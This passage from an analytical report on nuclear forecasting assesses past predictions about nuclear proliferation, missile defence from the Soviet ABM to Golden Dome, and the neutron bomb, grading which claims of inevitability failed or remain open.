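Miller attributes the change to learning from early mistakes. In the 1950s the analysts wrongly credited each of seven countries, including Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany, with nuclear intentions at least twice, and they judged those countries much more accurately afterwards. He also tested other explanations. Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but the estimates had already improved by 1960. The first spy satellites mostly photographed other countries' programmes. The analysts did not start using vaguer language either. Some correct forecasts may have come true partly because American officials read them and acted.

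Miller and Yusuf measured different things. Yusuf compared lists of countries that might build the bomb with the few that did, while Miller scored judgements about intent that were definite enough to be right or wrong. The agencies had a good record when they made definite judgements, but the public mostly heard such lists.

In *The Oracles of Proliferation* (2011), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas traces the use of "proliferation" for nuclear weapons to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in April 1961. He argues that the word, borrowed from the biology of cell division, made people imagine the spread as an automatic process that governments could slow down but not reverse. Experts then remembered the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb and forgot those that surprised them by giving it up. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, but American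 intelligence stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished. When no weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, many experts first suggested that someone had moved them to Syria or destroyed them.

The argument fits outside experts better than officials. The agencies Miller studied became good at predicting abstention in the same years the word was catching on, so it cannot have misled everyone who used it. Some of the pessimism also predates the word, since the twelve-country study and Kennedy's debate remark both date from 1960.

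### Wrong or heeded?

Kennedy's 1963 forecast may have failed because it was mistaken or because governments acted on it. He made the forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful", which referred to a test ban. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that still allowed underground tests. American analysts wrote in 1964 that the treaty posed no significant technical problem for a small weapons programme. If people did prevent the outcome Kennedy feared, they must have done so mostly by other means.

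The main agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed from 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civil nuclear industry. In return, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 promise to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Miller (2015) reports one scholar's argument that the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany joined the treaty, but India did not.

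Nearly every country has now joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have left and built a bomb. This record is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because governments that wanted the bomb could decline to sign. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons.

To tell whether a forecast was mistaken or was heeded as a warning, a historian would need to know what each government wanted before it came under pressure, and why it stopped. Canada could have built a bomb but chose not to before any treaty existed, so anyone who expected a Canadian bomb was mistaken. Taiwan started a secret programme in the 1960s, after China's test, and South Korea started one in the 1970s. Both gave up under American pressure, so in those cases a warning was heeded. West Germany is a mixed case. Its leaders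 considered a bomb because they doubted American protection, but they feared the Soviet response and opposition at home, and preferred to share control of American weapons. Miller's appendix faults the estimates of the 1960s for giving treaty limits too much weight in the German case, and the early ones for overlooking American opposition.

Evidence from 1963 suggests that Kennedy's forecast was too high even before anyone acted on it. McNamara had rated the motivation of most of his eight countries as low or unclear, and Kennedy's total for 1975 was higher than a count that included all eight. Later efforts stopped some countries that did want the bomb from getting it, though most of these were not on McNamara's list.

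One group at the time did make a forecast that depended on what people did. In 1965 President Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation concluded that a major American effort might halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. That conclusion looks right. But the committee also thought other countries were unlikely to abstain from acquiring them indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. The arms race continued for another twenty years, and nearly all the other countries still abstained.

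Fears of a chain reaction were partly justified. An American *Draft Position Paper* on a possible Chinese test predicted that it would push several other countries towards a decision on nuclear weapons, and that each of them might force its rivals to follow. China's test in 1964 did push India towards a bomb, and India's test pushed Pakistan towards one. But the chain stopped there, and Japan, which had at least as much reason as India to fear China, did not build a bomb.

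### Who might be next

In *Toward a More Proliferated World*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) expected the pressure toward proliferation to grow over the following ten to twenty years. They described seven trends, including more dangerous regions, weaker trust in American protection and less effective sanctions, and used them to assess South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. They explicitly did not predict how many new nuclear states there would be, which avoids Kennedy's mistake but also means their forecast can't be scored as his can.

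South Korea has the strongest technical base of the three and faces a nuclear-armed North Korea. Polls there regularly find about 70% support for a national bomb, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said the country might build one if the threat grew. Three months later he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the treaty in return for a larger say in American nuclear planning. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a bomb. But in November 2025 the United States agreed to support steps towards civil uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing in South Korea. Both would shorten the time the country would need to make a weapon.

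Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 and again in 2023 that his country would get a bomb if Iran did. Saudi Arabia has little nuclear industry of its own, but it signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025. President Erdoğan of Turkey complained in 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles but told Turkey it could not have them. Turkey is in NATO and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would risk losing American protection and much of its trade if it built a bomb.

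Iran came closest technically. Just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors estimated that it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By the end of that year they still could not verify where the uranium was. The bombing damaged Iran's capacity, but it may also have given Iranian leaders more reason to build a weapon. If they did, that would test the crown prince's statement.

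Four states have built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every fourteen years. If new nuclear states kept appearing at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within ten years would be about 50%. Only North Korea has joined since 1990, and at that slower rate the chance would be about 25%. Anyone who expects several new nuclear states within a decade is forecasting a sharp break with the record, and needs evidence that particular governments have decided to build weapons, not just that they could.

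## Missile defence

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear missiles, and neither could stop such an attack. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems were meant to do so by tracking incoming warheads with radar and launching interceptors at them. Some officials expected these systems to spread across both countries regardless of what anyone wanted, while other people thought they would never work.

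### The Soviet defence that stopped at Moscow

In 1964 the Soviet Union paraded a large new missile that the announcer said could intercept ballistic missiles at great distances. By the next year American analysts had concluded that an ABM system was going up around Moscow. In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1965), they wrote that they believed the Soviets "will deploy ABM defenses for major urban-industrial areas". They added that by 1975 the Soviet Union could defend some 20 to 30 areas containing a quarter of its people and more than half of its industry, but that they could not estimate the scale or timing with confidence. In the late 1960s the projections went as high as 7,000 launchers.

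The forecast rested mostly on inference. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, recalled the assumption that nobody would defend one city and nowhere else, which he called "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect" in *Long Road to Reykjavik*. Analysts also disagreed about the purpose of new missile sites in the north-west of the Soviet Union. The official estimate was that they were probably for shooting down aircraft, but the heads of Army, Air Force and Defense Department intelligence thought they were more likely for stopping missiles. It was not clear that the missile from the parade fitted these sites, as Manteuffel recounts in *An enigma behind the curtain*.

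The sites turned out to hold the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, explains the mistake in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. American bombers planned to attack at low altitude, where a high-altitude missile was of little use, so some analysts concluded that the SA-5 must have another purpose. They had forgotten that the Soviet Union also had to worry about other countries' aircraft.

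The Soviet Union deployed a missile defence only around Moscow. It had 64 launchers there in the 1970s, fewer than the 96 that American analysts had expected around the capital alone, and later rebuilt the system with 100. The United States had expected a nationwide system and developed missiles that carried several warheads each, partly to overwhelm it. It deployed these missiles from 1970, although no nationwide system had appeared.

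Later accounts make the forecast sound firmer than it was. Garthoff notes that the estimates described widespread deployment "only as a potential development". In his audit of nuclear forecasts, Yusuf reports the 20 to 30 defended areas as a prediction, but the analysts had written "could".

### The thin American system

McNamara opposed an American ABM system for years. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), he told President Johnson in December 1966 that the United States could not keep a first system at its initial size. On 18 September 1967 he nevertheless announced a "thin" defence, costing about $5 billion, against the few missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. In the same speech he warned of a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry", and said that pressures would develop to expand the thin system into a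 heavy one against Soviet missiles.

A newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race* (1967), pointed out that McNamara's own decision to deploy a missile defence against China was an example of the momentum he had warned about. In January he had told senators that the country did not need to decide on such a defence that year. He had produced no new evidence of a Chinese threat since then, but political pressure had grown. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, also attributes the decision to pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and hawks in Congress.

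Time's *The Missing Card* lists the Army, Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and several leading Democratic senators as supporters of a heavy system, and quotes a general who said that "you protect against your main threat", meaning Russia. It also calls the risk that the thin shield would grow into a heavy one perhaps the most convincing objection to it.

The American decision soon looked more certain in hindsight than it had been. The Spectator (1967) wrote that the decision "had long seemed almost inevitable", and quoted its own forecast from the previous December as support. But in that forecast it had only called an eventual American system part of "the most plausible prediction".

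Johnson's plan for a thin system, called Sentinel, put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and many residents objected. In 1969 President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities to protect missile silos, and renamed the system Safeguard. The Senate came within one vote of stopping it. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site. By agreeing to stay largely undefended, each country gave the other less reason to build more missiles.

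The only American site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. That was the exact date set four years earlier, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). The site had 30 long-range and 70 short-range interceptors, according to nuclearabms.info. The House of Representatives voted on 2 October to close it, and in February 1976 the Army shut down the radar that guided the interceptors. A hundred interceptors could do little against a Soviet force that was putting several warheads on each missile. The interceptors' own nuclear explosions might also have blinded the radar.

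### Why long-range missiles are hard to stop

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Its rocket burns for the first three to five minutes. The flame makes the missile easy to see, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for about twenty minutes. In the last minute or less, it falls through the atmosphere at about seven kilometres a second.

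Most defences against long-range missiles try to intercept the warhead while it coasts through space, because that phase lasts longest, but decoys also work best then. With no air to slow it, a light, metal-coated balloon travels alongside a heavy warhead and can look the same to radar. Air strips the balloons away during the final fall, but by then defenders have only seconds to act, and an interceptor can protect only a small area.

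An attacker can also send more warheads than the defence has interceptors. A defender who fires several interceptors at each warhead has to buy several more every time the attacker adds one, and can win that contest only if those interceptors cost less than the extra warhead. McNamara made this argument in 1967. According to Time, supporters of a thick defence calculated that a Soviet surprise attack would kill at least 120 million Americans if the country had a thin defence, and 30 million if it had a thick one. McNamara replied that the Soviets would add warheads until the figure was back at 120 million.

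The present American system shows how the numbers work. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and put interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to stop a small attack by North Korea. By the end of 2017 it had 44 of them. They had hit their targets in 10 of 18 tests, a success rate of 0.56. If each shot is independent, the chance that four interceptors all miss one warhead is

0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.037,

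so four interceptors have about a 96% chance of destroying it, and 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads. In October 2017 President Trump said that American missiles could knock out a missile 97% of the time. That is roughly the figure for four shots, not one.

Even on these assumptions, the chance of stopping all eleven warheads is 0.963 to the 11th power, or about 66%, so at least one warhead would get through about a third of the time.

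But the shots are unlikely to be independent. Interceptors of the same design share the same flaws, so if one mistakes a balloon for a warhead, the next three probably will too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker has a decoy that fools every interceptor, and that otherwise each shot succeeds 70% of the time. The average success rate is still 56%. But the chance that four interceptors destroy a given warhead falls from 96% to 0.8 × (1 − 0.3⁴), or about 79%, and extra interceptors cannot raise it above 80%. The chance of stopping all eleven warheads rises a little, to 73%, but there is now a 20% chance that all eleven get through, which would be practically impossible if the shots were independent. A president who assumed independence might take risks in a crisis that would be unacceptable given a 20% chance of total failure.

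Decoys also use up interceptors. If each of the eleven warheads travels with nine decoys that the defenders cannot tell from warheads, the defenders face 110 objects. If they fire one interceptor at each of 44 objects, they can expect to destroy two or three warheads, and the other eight or nine get through.

The test record is also a generous guide to war, since the testers knew roughly when and where the target would fly.

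### Reagan and the space-based plans

A defence that destroyed missiles while their rockets were still burning would avoid most of these problems, because the missiles would not yet have released their warheads and decoys. That was the attraction of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, asked American scientists for the means of "rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". He said "I believe we can do it", but acknowledged that the task would probably take decades and might not be finished by the end of the century.

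The early plans relied on lasers and particle beams, some of them in orbit, which could reach a missile thousands of kilometres away almost instantly. The American Physical Society (APS), the main association of American physicists, set up a study group from universities, industry and weapons laboratories to assess them. The *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, published in 1987 by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and others, found that most crucial parts of such a weapon needed to improve by several factors of ten.

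Chemical lasers, the most developed type, had produced beams of more than 200 kilowatts but needed at least a hundred times that. Excimer lasers had produced pulses of about 10,000 joules but needed 100 million, ten thousand times as much. An attacker could also use decoys, redesign its missiles or attack the orbiting weapons, which might be easier and cheaper than building the defence.

The study group said that nobody yet knew enough to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that finding out would take at least a decade of intensive research even in the best circumstances. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought this too pessimistic and argued with the group's two chairmen in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (1987).

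The programme then moved to Brilliant Pebbles, a simpler idea that the group had not reviewed in detail. Small orbiting interceptors would find missiles with their own sensors and ram them. Baucom (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, says the design used mostly off-the-shelf technology and blames its cancellation on opposition in Congress and a lack of interest in the Clinton administration.

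In May 1993 Les Aspin, Clinton's defense secretary, declared "the end of the 'Star Wars' era", the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Star Wars’ Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus*. He gave priority to ground-based defences against short-range missiles. According to the Roanoke Times, he said the space-based weapons had been designed for a threat that had "receded to the vanishing point". The Soviet Union had collapsed, so the programme ended before anyone found out whether it could work.

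### What interceptors have done in war

Defence against short-range missiles was the easier problem, but it began badly. In the 1991 Gulf War the US Army said its Patriot interceptors had stopped most of the Iraqi missiles they engaged. Congress's auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements.

Israel's Iron Dome, which entered service in 2011, has done much better. It defends against rockets with ranges of up to about 70 kilometres, which fly far more slowly than intercontinental warheads and carry no decoys. Its computers predict where each rocket will land, and the system saves interceptors by not firing at those heading for open ground. Each interceptor costs around $50,000, often many times the price of the rocket it destroys, but much less than the damage a rocket can do in a town.

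Israel says Iron Dome stops about 90% of the rockets it engages. In the 2014 Gaza war that meant about 735 interceptions, out of some 4,500 rockets and mortar shells fired. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from videos that the true rate was far lower, because many interceptors approached at angles unlikely to destroy the warhead. Outsiders cannot settle the argument without Israel's data. Few Israelis died from the rockets, but that is partly because of sirens and shelters. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fired thousands of rockets within hours, overwhelming some of the batteries.

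Iran's ballistic missiles are a harder test. They fly well over 1,000 kilometres, rise into space and come down at perhaps half the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

| Attack on Israel | Ballistic missiles launched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 120, with some 200 drones and cruise missiles | Israel said it and its allies stopped 99% of everything launched |
| October 2024 | About 180 to 200 | Israel said it stopped most, but more than 30 hit one air base |
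| June 2025, over 12 days | About 550 | Israel said it stopped 86%; about 30 hit populated areas |

The 99% figure overstates how well the defence works, because drones are slow and easy to shoot down given hours of warning, and American officials thought about half of Iran's ballistic missiles had failed by themselves. The October figure may understate it, because Israel could have chosen to protect other places before empty parts of an air base. The June 2025 figure is the most useful of the three, since it covers a long attack by missiles alone. At 86%, about one missile in seven gets through. That is tolerable when the missiles carry ordinary explosives, but a handful of nuclear warheads would be enough to destroy the country's main cities.

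The June war also used up interceptors faster than factories could replace them. American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which cost about $13 million each, to help defend Israel. That was around a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors the United States had ever bought. It was then buying about a dozen a year, and at that pace replacing 100 would take more than eight years. The Pentagon has since sought much higher production.

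Nobody has fired an intercontinental missile in war, so tests remain the only evidence about stopping one. Israeli interceptors have hit fast warheads outside the atmosphere in combat, which many people once doubted was possible, but this does not show that they could do so against good decoys or hundreds of missiles arriving together.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump revived Reagan's aim by ordering a missile shield for the whole United States, which he soon renamed Golden Dome. That May he said it would forever end the missile threat to the American homeland. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, he also said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, before he left office.

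The Golden Dome plan includes orbiting interceptors like Brilliant Pebbles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these interceptors the plan's most contentious element. They would circle the Earth quickly in low orbit, so at any moment only a few would be close enough to reach a missile in the minutes before its rocket burns out.

*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, estimates that a system meeting the goals of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and operate for 20 years. The design has 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Russia has more than 300 land-based intercontinental missiles. The space layer accounts for about 60% of the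 cost, or around $72 billion for each missile it could engage at the same time.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion. He told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Hussein (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the CBO called its design "one illustrative approach", so the CBO's estimate and Guetlein's may describe different systems. A much smaller space layer would cost much less but stop fewer missiles.

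The programme's near-term aims are already narrower than Trump's. The first phase concentrates on deterring a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a "rogue nation", according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026). By August 2026 the Pentagon had committed 90% of the programme's funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). In November the programme's deputy director said that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing it, DefenseScoop reported in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

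Scoles (2026) wrote in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the constellation of orbiting weapons "does not yet exist", though companies were competing to build it. The defences in service were older ones, including the interceptors in Alaska and California. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman (2026) cites Golden Dome's expected cost, partisan disputes and its association with Trump personally as threats to its survival.

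### The grades

The forecast that the Soviet Union would build a nationwide missile defence was wrong, but this report does not count it as a claim of inevitability, because the analysts wrote "we believe", which on Sherman Kent's scale means only "probable". They were almost certain only that Soviet research on missile defence would continue, and it did. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty may have prevented some Soviet deployment, but the Soviet Union had stopped short of the expected number of launchers at Moscow before the treaty was signed.

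McNamara made the claim that *a thin American system will inevitably grow* both privately and publicly. In private, he told Johnson that the country could not keep the system at its original size. This fielding claim **failed**, because the system shrank to one site and then closed. In his 1967 speech, he presented growth as a danger, so the public version was a warning. The growth he feared did not happen, partly because of the treaty he had hoped for. The present American system has grown from a planned 30 interceptors to 44 and may become part of something far larger. This does not show that the first system was bound to grow, because the present one began almost thirty years after the first closed and has a different purpose.

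The claim that *defences will make missiles obsolete* has also **failed** in Reagan's version. More than four decades later, no country has the means he asked for. But he was expressing a hope and asking for research, so his words should not be counted either. Trump's version is a dominance claim with a date, and it is **open** until his term ends in January 2029. The claim is unlikely to hold because the first phase has narrow aims.

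An undated claim that something "will never work" can be refuted by a single success but never proved, whereas an undated forecast that something will happen can never fail. As a claim about missile interception in general, "it will never work" **failed**. An American interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space in 1984, although the Army had heated the target to make it easier to see, and Israel has since made thousands of interceptions in war. A narrower version has survived. In 1967 an expert at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, told Time that "there can be no perfect defense against nuclear missiles". Nothing since then has contradicted him, but his claim has to stay **open** because it can never be proved.

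## The neutron bomb

The short-range interceptors at the American missile defence site in North Dakota carried neutron warheads for a few months in 1975, and the public took little notice. In 1977 a newspaper reported that the United States was preparing to make similar warheads for battlefield weapons in Europe, and the dispute that followed lasted four years. The United States built the warheads in 1981 but kept them on its own territory and scrapped them after the Cold War.

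### A small hydrogen bomb for use against tanks

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that kills more by radiation and less by blast than other nuclear weapons. The Pentagon called it an enhanced radiation weapon. A full-size hydrogen bomb usually has a uranium casing, which splits when it absorbs the fast neutrons released by fusion, adding to the explosion. The neutron bomb's designers left this casing out so that the neutrons would escape. Jackson reported in *Neutron bomb waiting, ready to go* (Guardian, August 1981) that tank armour cut the radiation reaching a crew by only about 20%.

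Jackson also quoted a 1976 US Army manual on the radiation's effects. A dose of 3,000 rads could disable a soldier within five minutes. He might partly recover after about 45 minutes but would die within about a week. A one-kiloton neutron warhead, as powerful as 1,000 tons of TNT, would give about 8,000 rads to people in the open up to half a mile away.

Biddle (1981), in *Neutron Bomb*, wrote that such a warhead would be about as effective against tank crews as a ten-kiloton fission weapon. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the ten-kiloton weapon wrecks buildings out to about 2.2 times the distance and over about 4.6 times the area. Using the neutron warhead instead spares nearly 80% of that area. This agrees with the "some 80 percent" less unintended damage given in *The Neutron Warhead* (Vardamis, 1978), an article by an American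 lieutenant colonel in the Army War College's journal.

About 65% of the neutron bomb's energy came out as blast and heat, although newspapers often described it as a weapon that killed people and left buildings standing. EBSCO's *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs* gives the example of a bomb that explodes 150 metres above the ground. People 690 metres away would receive about 8,000 rads, but the blast would probably kill anyone in the open at that distance anyway.

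The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had 19,500 tanks facing Western Europe and NATO had 7,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Neutron bomb*. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop the tanks without them, but many of the weapons would have exploded in West Germany. In a 1955 war game, planners assumed 335 warheads would go off in two days, 268 of them on West German soil, and estimated that 1.5 million people would die. Helmut Schmidt, later the West German chancellor, said in 1962 that such weapons "will not defend Europe, but destroy it". A warhead that killed tank crews but did less damage to nearby towns seemed an obvious improvement.

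The debate was mostly about whether a more usable nuclear weapon made war less likely. Supporters said the Soviet Union would be more afraid of a weapon NATO might actually fire. Opponents said a president would be more tempted to fire it, and that a small nuclear war would then grow into a large one. Senator Mark Hatfield, who led the opposition in the Senate, said that because the weapon was more precise "there is more temptation to use it".

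### The decisions of 1977 to 1981

Samuel Cohen, a consultant to the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out the idea in 1958, and the United States tested a neutron device in 1962. The Pentagon showed little interest until the 1970s, when its battlefield warheads were ageing. On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post reported that money for a "neutron killer warhead" was in the budget of the agency that developed nuclear weapons. President Carter, in office for less than five months, had not known about it. Harold Brown, his defense secretary, said later that without the Post's articles the warheads would have gone into service "and nobody would have noticed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017).

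The Senate voted 43 to 42 that July to let Carter decide whether to produce the weapon. Carter wanted the European allies to commit to accepting it before he decided on production, and they wanted him to decide first. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) shows from Dutch, German and American records that no ally wanted to be the only host. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, the journalist Richard Burt described allies who hoped to tell their voters that they were only following American advice.

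By March 1978 negotiators had a compromise that would let the reluctant governments accept the weapon without saying much. That month the Dutch parliament formally forbade its deployment in the Netherlands (The Press, *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin*, 1978). Carter thought the allies' assurances too vague and cancelled the meeting at which NATO was to announce the deal. On a fishing trip to Georgia he decided not to produce the weapon, but his advisers persuaded him to leave the option open. On 7 April he announced that he would "defer production" and that the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint (Carter, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, 1978). The announcement deeply embarrassed Schmidt, who had privately won his cabinet's support for the weapon.

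Carter also ordered new ordinary warheads that technicians could convert into neutron warheads by adding a component. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, argues from declassified papers that the United States was making the parts from 1978. He quotes Carter telling the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss in March 1980 that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Jackson reported, however, that a Senate committee had complained in 1979 that the components were not in production. Carter may have exaggerated to reassure a conservative ally. But the parts were at a plant in Texas in August 1981, so work on them had begun before the next president's order.

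On 6 August 1981 President Reagan signed a directive to produce neutron warheads and stockpile them only in the United States. He did not ask the allies for any commitment. In February his secretary of state had promised them full consultation before any decision on production. In June the British defence secretary described a narrower promise to consult before any decision to deploy the weapon in Europe (Hansard 1981), and Reagan's order was consistent with that promise. The United States made about 380 neutron warheads for the short-range Lance missile, along with shells for eight-inch guns. The Christian Science Monitor reported that aircraft could take them to Europe in eight hours.

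The neutron warheads never went to Europe. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that a surprise Soviet invasion was no longer a realistic threat, and ordered the elimination of all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The warheads left service by 1992, and the last shell was destroyed in 2003.

### What people predicted

Supporters said the weapon was needed and opponents said it was dangerous, but few on either side called it inevitable. Vardamis came closest, writing shortly before Carter's deferral that production "has a momentum of its own that cannot be slowed". But earlier in the article he called the weapon's future "by no means secure", and he introduced the claim about momentum with "one suspects". That hedge excludes the claim from the count, as "we believe" excluded the forecast of a nationwide Soviet missile defence. Without the hedge, the claim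 would have been only partly right. Carter delayed the finished warheads for three years, though the work on the parts suggests that the programme had some momentum.

Vardamis made a firmer forecast about a strategic neutron bomb, which an aggressor could use to kill a city's people and keep its factories. He was "almost certain" that scientists would develop one, a phrase that meets Sherman Kent's threshold for near-certainty. No country is known to have built such a weapon, but Vardamis gave no date and wrote that it might lie far in the future, so his claim that it would be built remains **open**.

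Other forecasts about the weapon were also wrong or doubtful. In November 1977 Haworth wrote in *Neutron politics* that there was "no question" of the United States making the warheads alone, and that if the Europeans refused them, "none will be made". Reagan proved this wrong within four years. The forecast was as confident as any inevitability claim, but it is not counted here because it predicted that the weapon would not arrive. In February 1981 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, said that the United States would "very probably" want to deploy the weapon in Europe, which is too weak a claim to count. A British minister answered that deployment was only "one of many possibilities" (Hansard). Later that year Ted Weiss, the weapon's leading opponent in the House of Representatives, was not optimistic about ever removing it from the arsenal, but it was gone in eleven years.

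Jackson wrote that Reagan's decision "was inevitable", but only after Reagan had made it. Two months earlier the House had voted 293 to 88 against Weiss's attempt to cut the money, so the decision was at least easy to predict by then.

The race argument played a smaller part here than in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Around 1960 Thomas Murray, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Time that he took it "for granted" that the Soviet Union was developing this kind of technology. But in 1978 Leonid Brezhnev offered to forgo the weapon if the United States did. Carter refused, saying that the Soviet Union had no use for it because nobody was threatening it with huge tank armies. If he was right, the Soviet Union was giving up little by making the offer, and the United States had little reason to race.

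### France, China and the Soviet Union

France considered a neutron weapon in 1978. *France's bombe surprise* (White, 1978) reports that in April the defence minister dismissed reports of a successful test as newspaper talk, while the foreign minister would neither confirm nor deny them. In June 1980 President Giscard d'Estaing announced that France had tested one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, French production began in 1982 and was cancelled in 1986. France's next short-range missile, Hadès, received a different thermonuclear warhead. France made only 30 of the 180 Hadès missiles it had planned and put them straight into storage.

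China faced Soviet tanks across its northern border and tested neutron devices in the 1980s. It publicly acknowledged the tests in 1999, while denying an American accusation that it had stolen weapon designs. There is no public evidence that it ever deployed the weapon, and by the end of the 1980s its relations with Moscow had improved.

The Soviet Union also carried out tests in the early 1980s, partly to learn what an American neutron bomb would do. In 2000 the CIA reported that Russia had inherited a small warhead with similar properties. By then Russia had lost its advantage in conventional forces and had to think about defending its own territory, as NATO had in the 1970s.

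### Why none went to Europe

Van Dijk thinks public protest did the most to stop the 1978 deployment, and that Dutch reluctance was important but secondary. The protests made hosting the weapon politically damaging. Opinion also shifted in the United States, where people favoured building it by 44% to 37% in August 1977, but opposition rose to 47% in 1978. Brown's remark suggests that publicity mattered too, since earlier neutron warheads had entered service quietly.

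But protest alone does not keep a weapon out. In December 1979 NATO agreed to base 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Much larger protests followed, but the missiles still began to arrive in 1983. European governments had wanted an answer to the new Soviet SS-20 missile and had jointly and publicly committed to these weapons, which they had never done for the neutron bomb. Oral histories collected by ADST, an American association that interviews former diplomats, suggest that the neutron bomb fiasco stiffened the Carter administration's resolve over the missiles. After 1981, NATO officials preferred to use their political capital on the missiles, and no ally asked for the neutron warheads.

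Doubts about the weapon's military value probably weakened support for it. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that soldiers who received ten times a lethal dose could still fight for about half an hour. Soviet commanders could also spread out their tanks. J. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, said that "If you could get three enemy tanks at once, you'd be happy". War games at Livermore suggested that stopping one Soviet armoured division would take 10 to 40 fission warheads or about 5 to 20 neutron warheads. Even the neutron warheads would have devastated the surrounding area. NATO's commanders still thought they were necessary, according to The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait*.

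Viola argues that Carter deferred production because he doubted the weapon's usefulness and feared escalation. That fits Carter's public remarks about nuclear war, but it fits less well with a note from August 1978, which Viola also quotes. Carter wrote that he would produce and deploy the weapon "if Europeans will commit to accept them". This suggests he deferred production because the allies had not made that commitment.

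Guided anti-tank missiles were another way to stop massed tanks. Jackson cited a Stockholm institute's finding that Israel had used such weapons to stop about 1,200 Syrian tanks within ten miles during its 1973 war with its Arab neighbours. He added that fifty of the missiles cost as much as one neutron shell. General Niles Fulwyler, who oversaw nuclear policy for the US Army, replied that NATO could never have enough of the missiles. They may have made European governments less eager to get neutron warheads, but the United States built the warheads anyway.

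The end of the Soviet threat explains why the United States scrapped the warheads in the early 1990s, but not why it had kept them in America for ten years before that, while Soviet tanks were still in East Germany.

### A success of restraint?

Scharre and Lamberth list the neutron bomb as a successful case of tacit cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s, with a norm against deployment. They count arms control as successful when it restrains a state's development, numbers, deployment or use of a weapon. The absence of neutron warheads from Europe meets part of that standard. But their account stops at the halted deployment of the late 1970s and omits Reagan's order to build the warheads.

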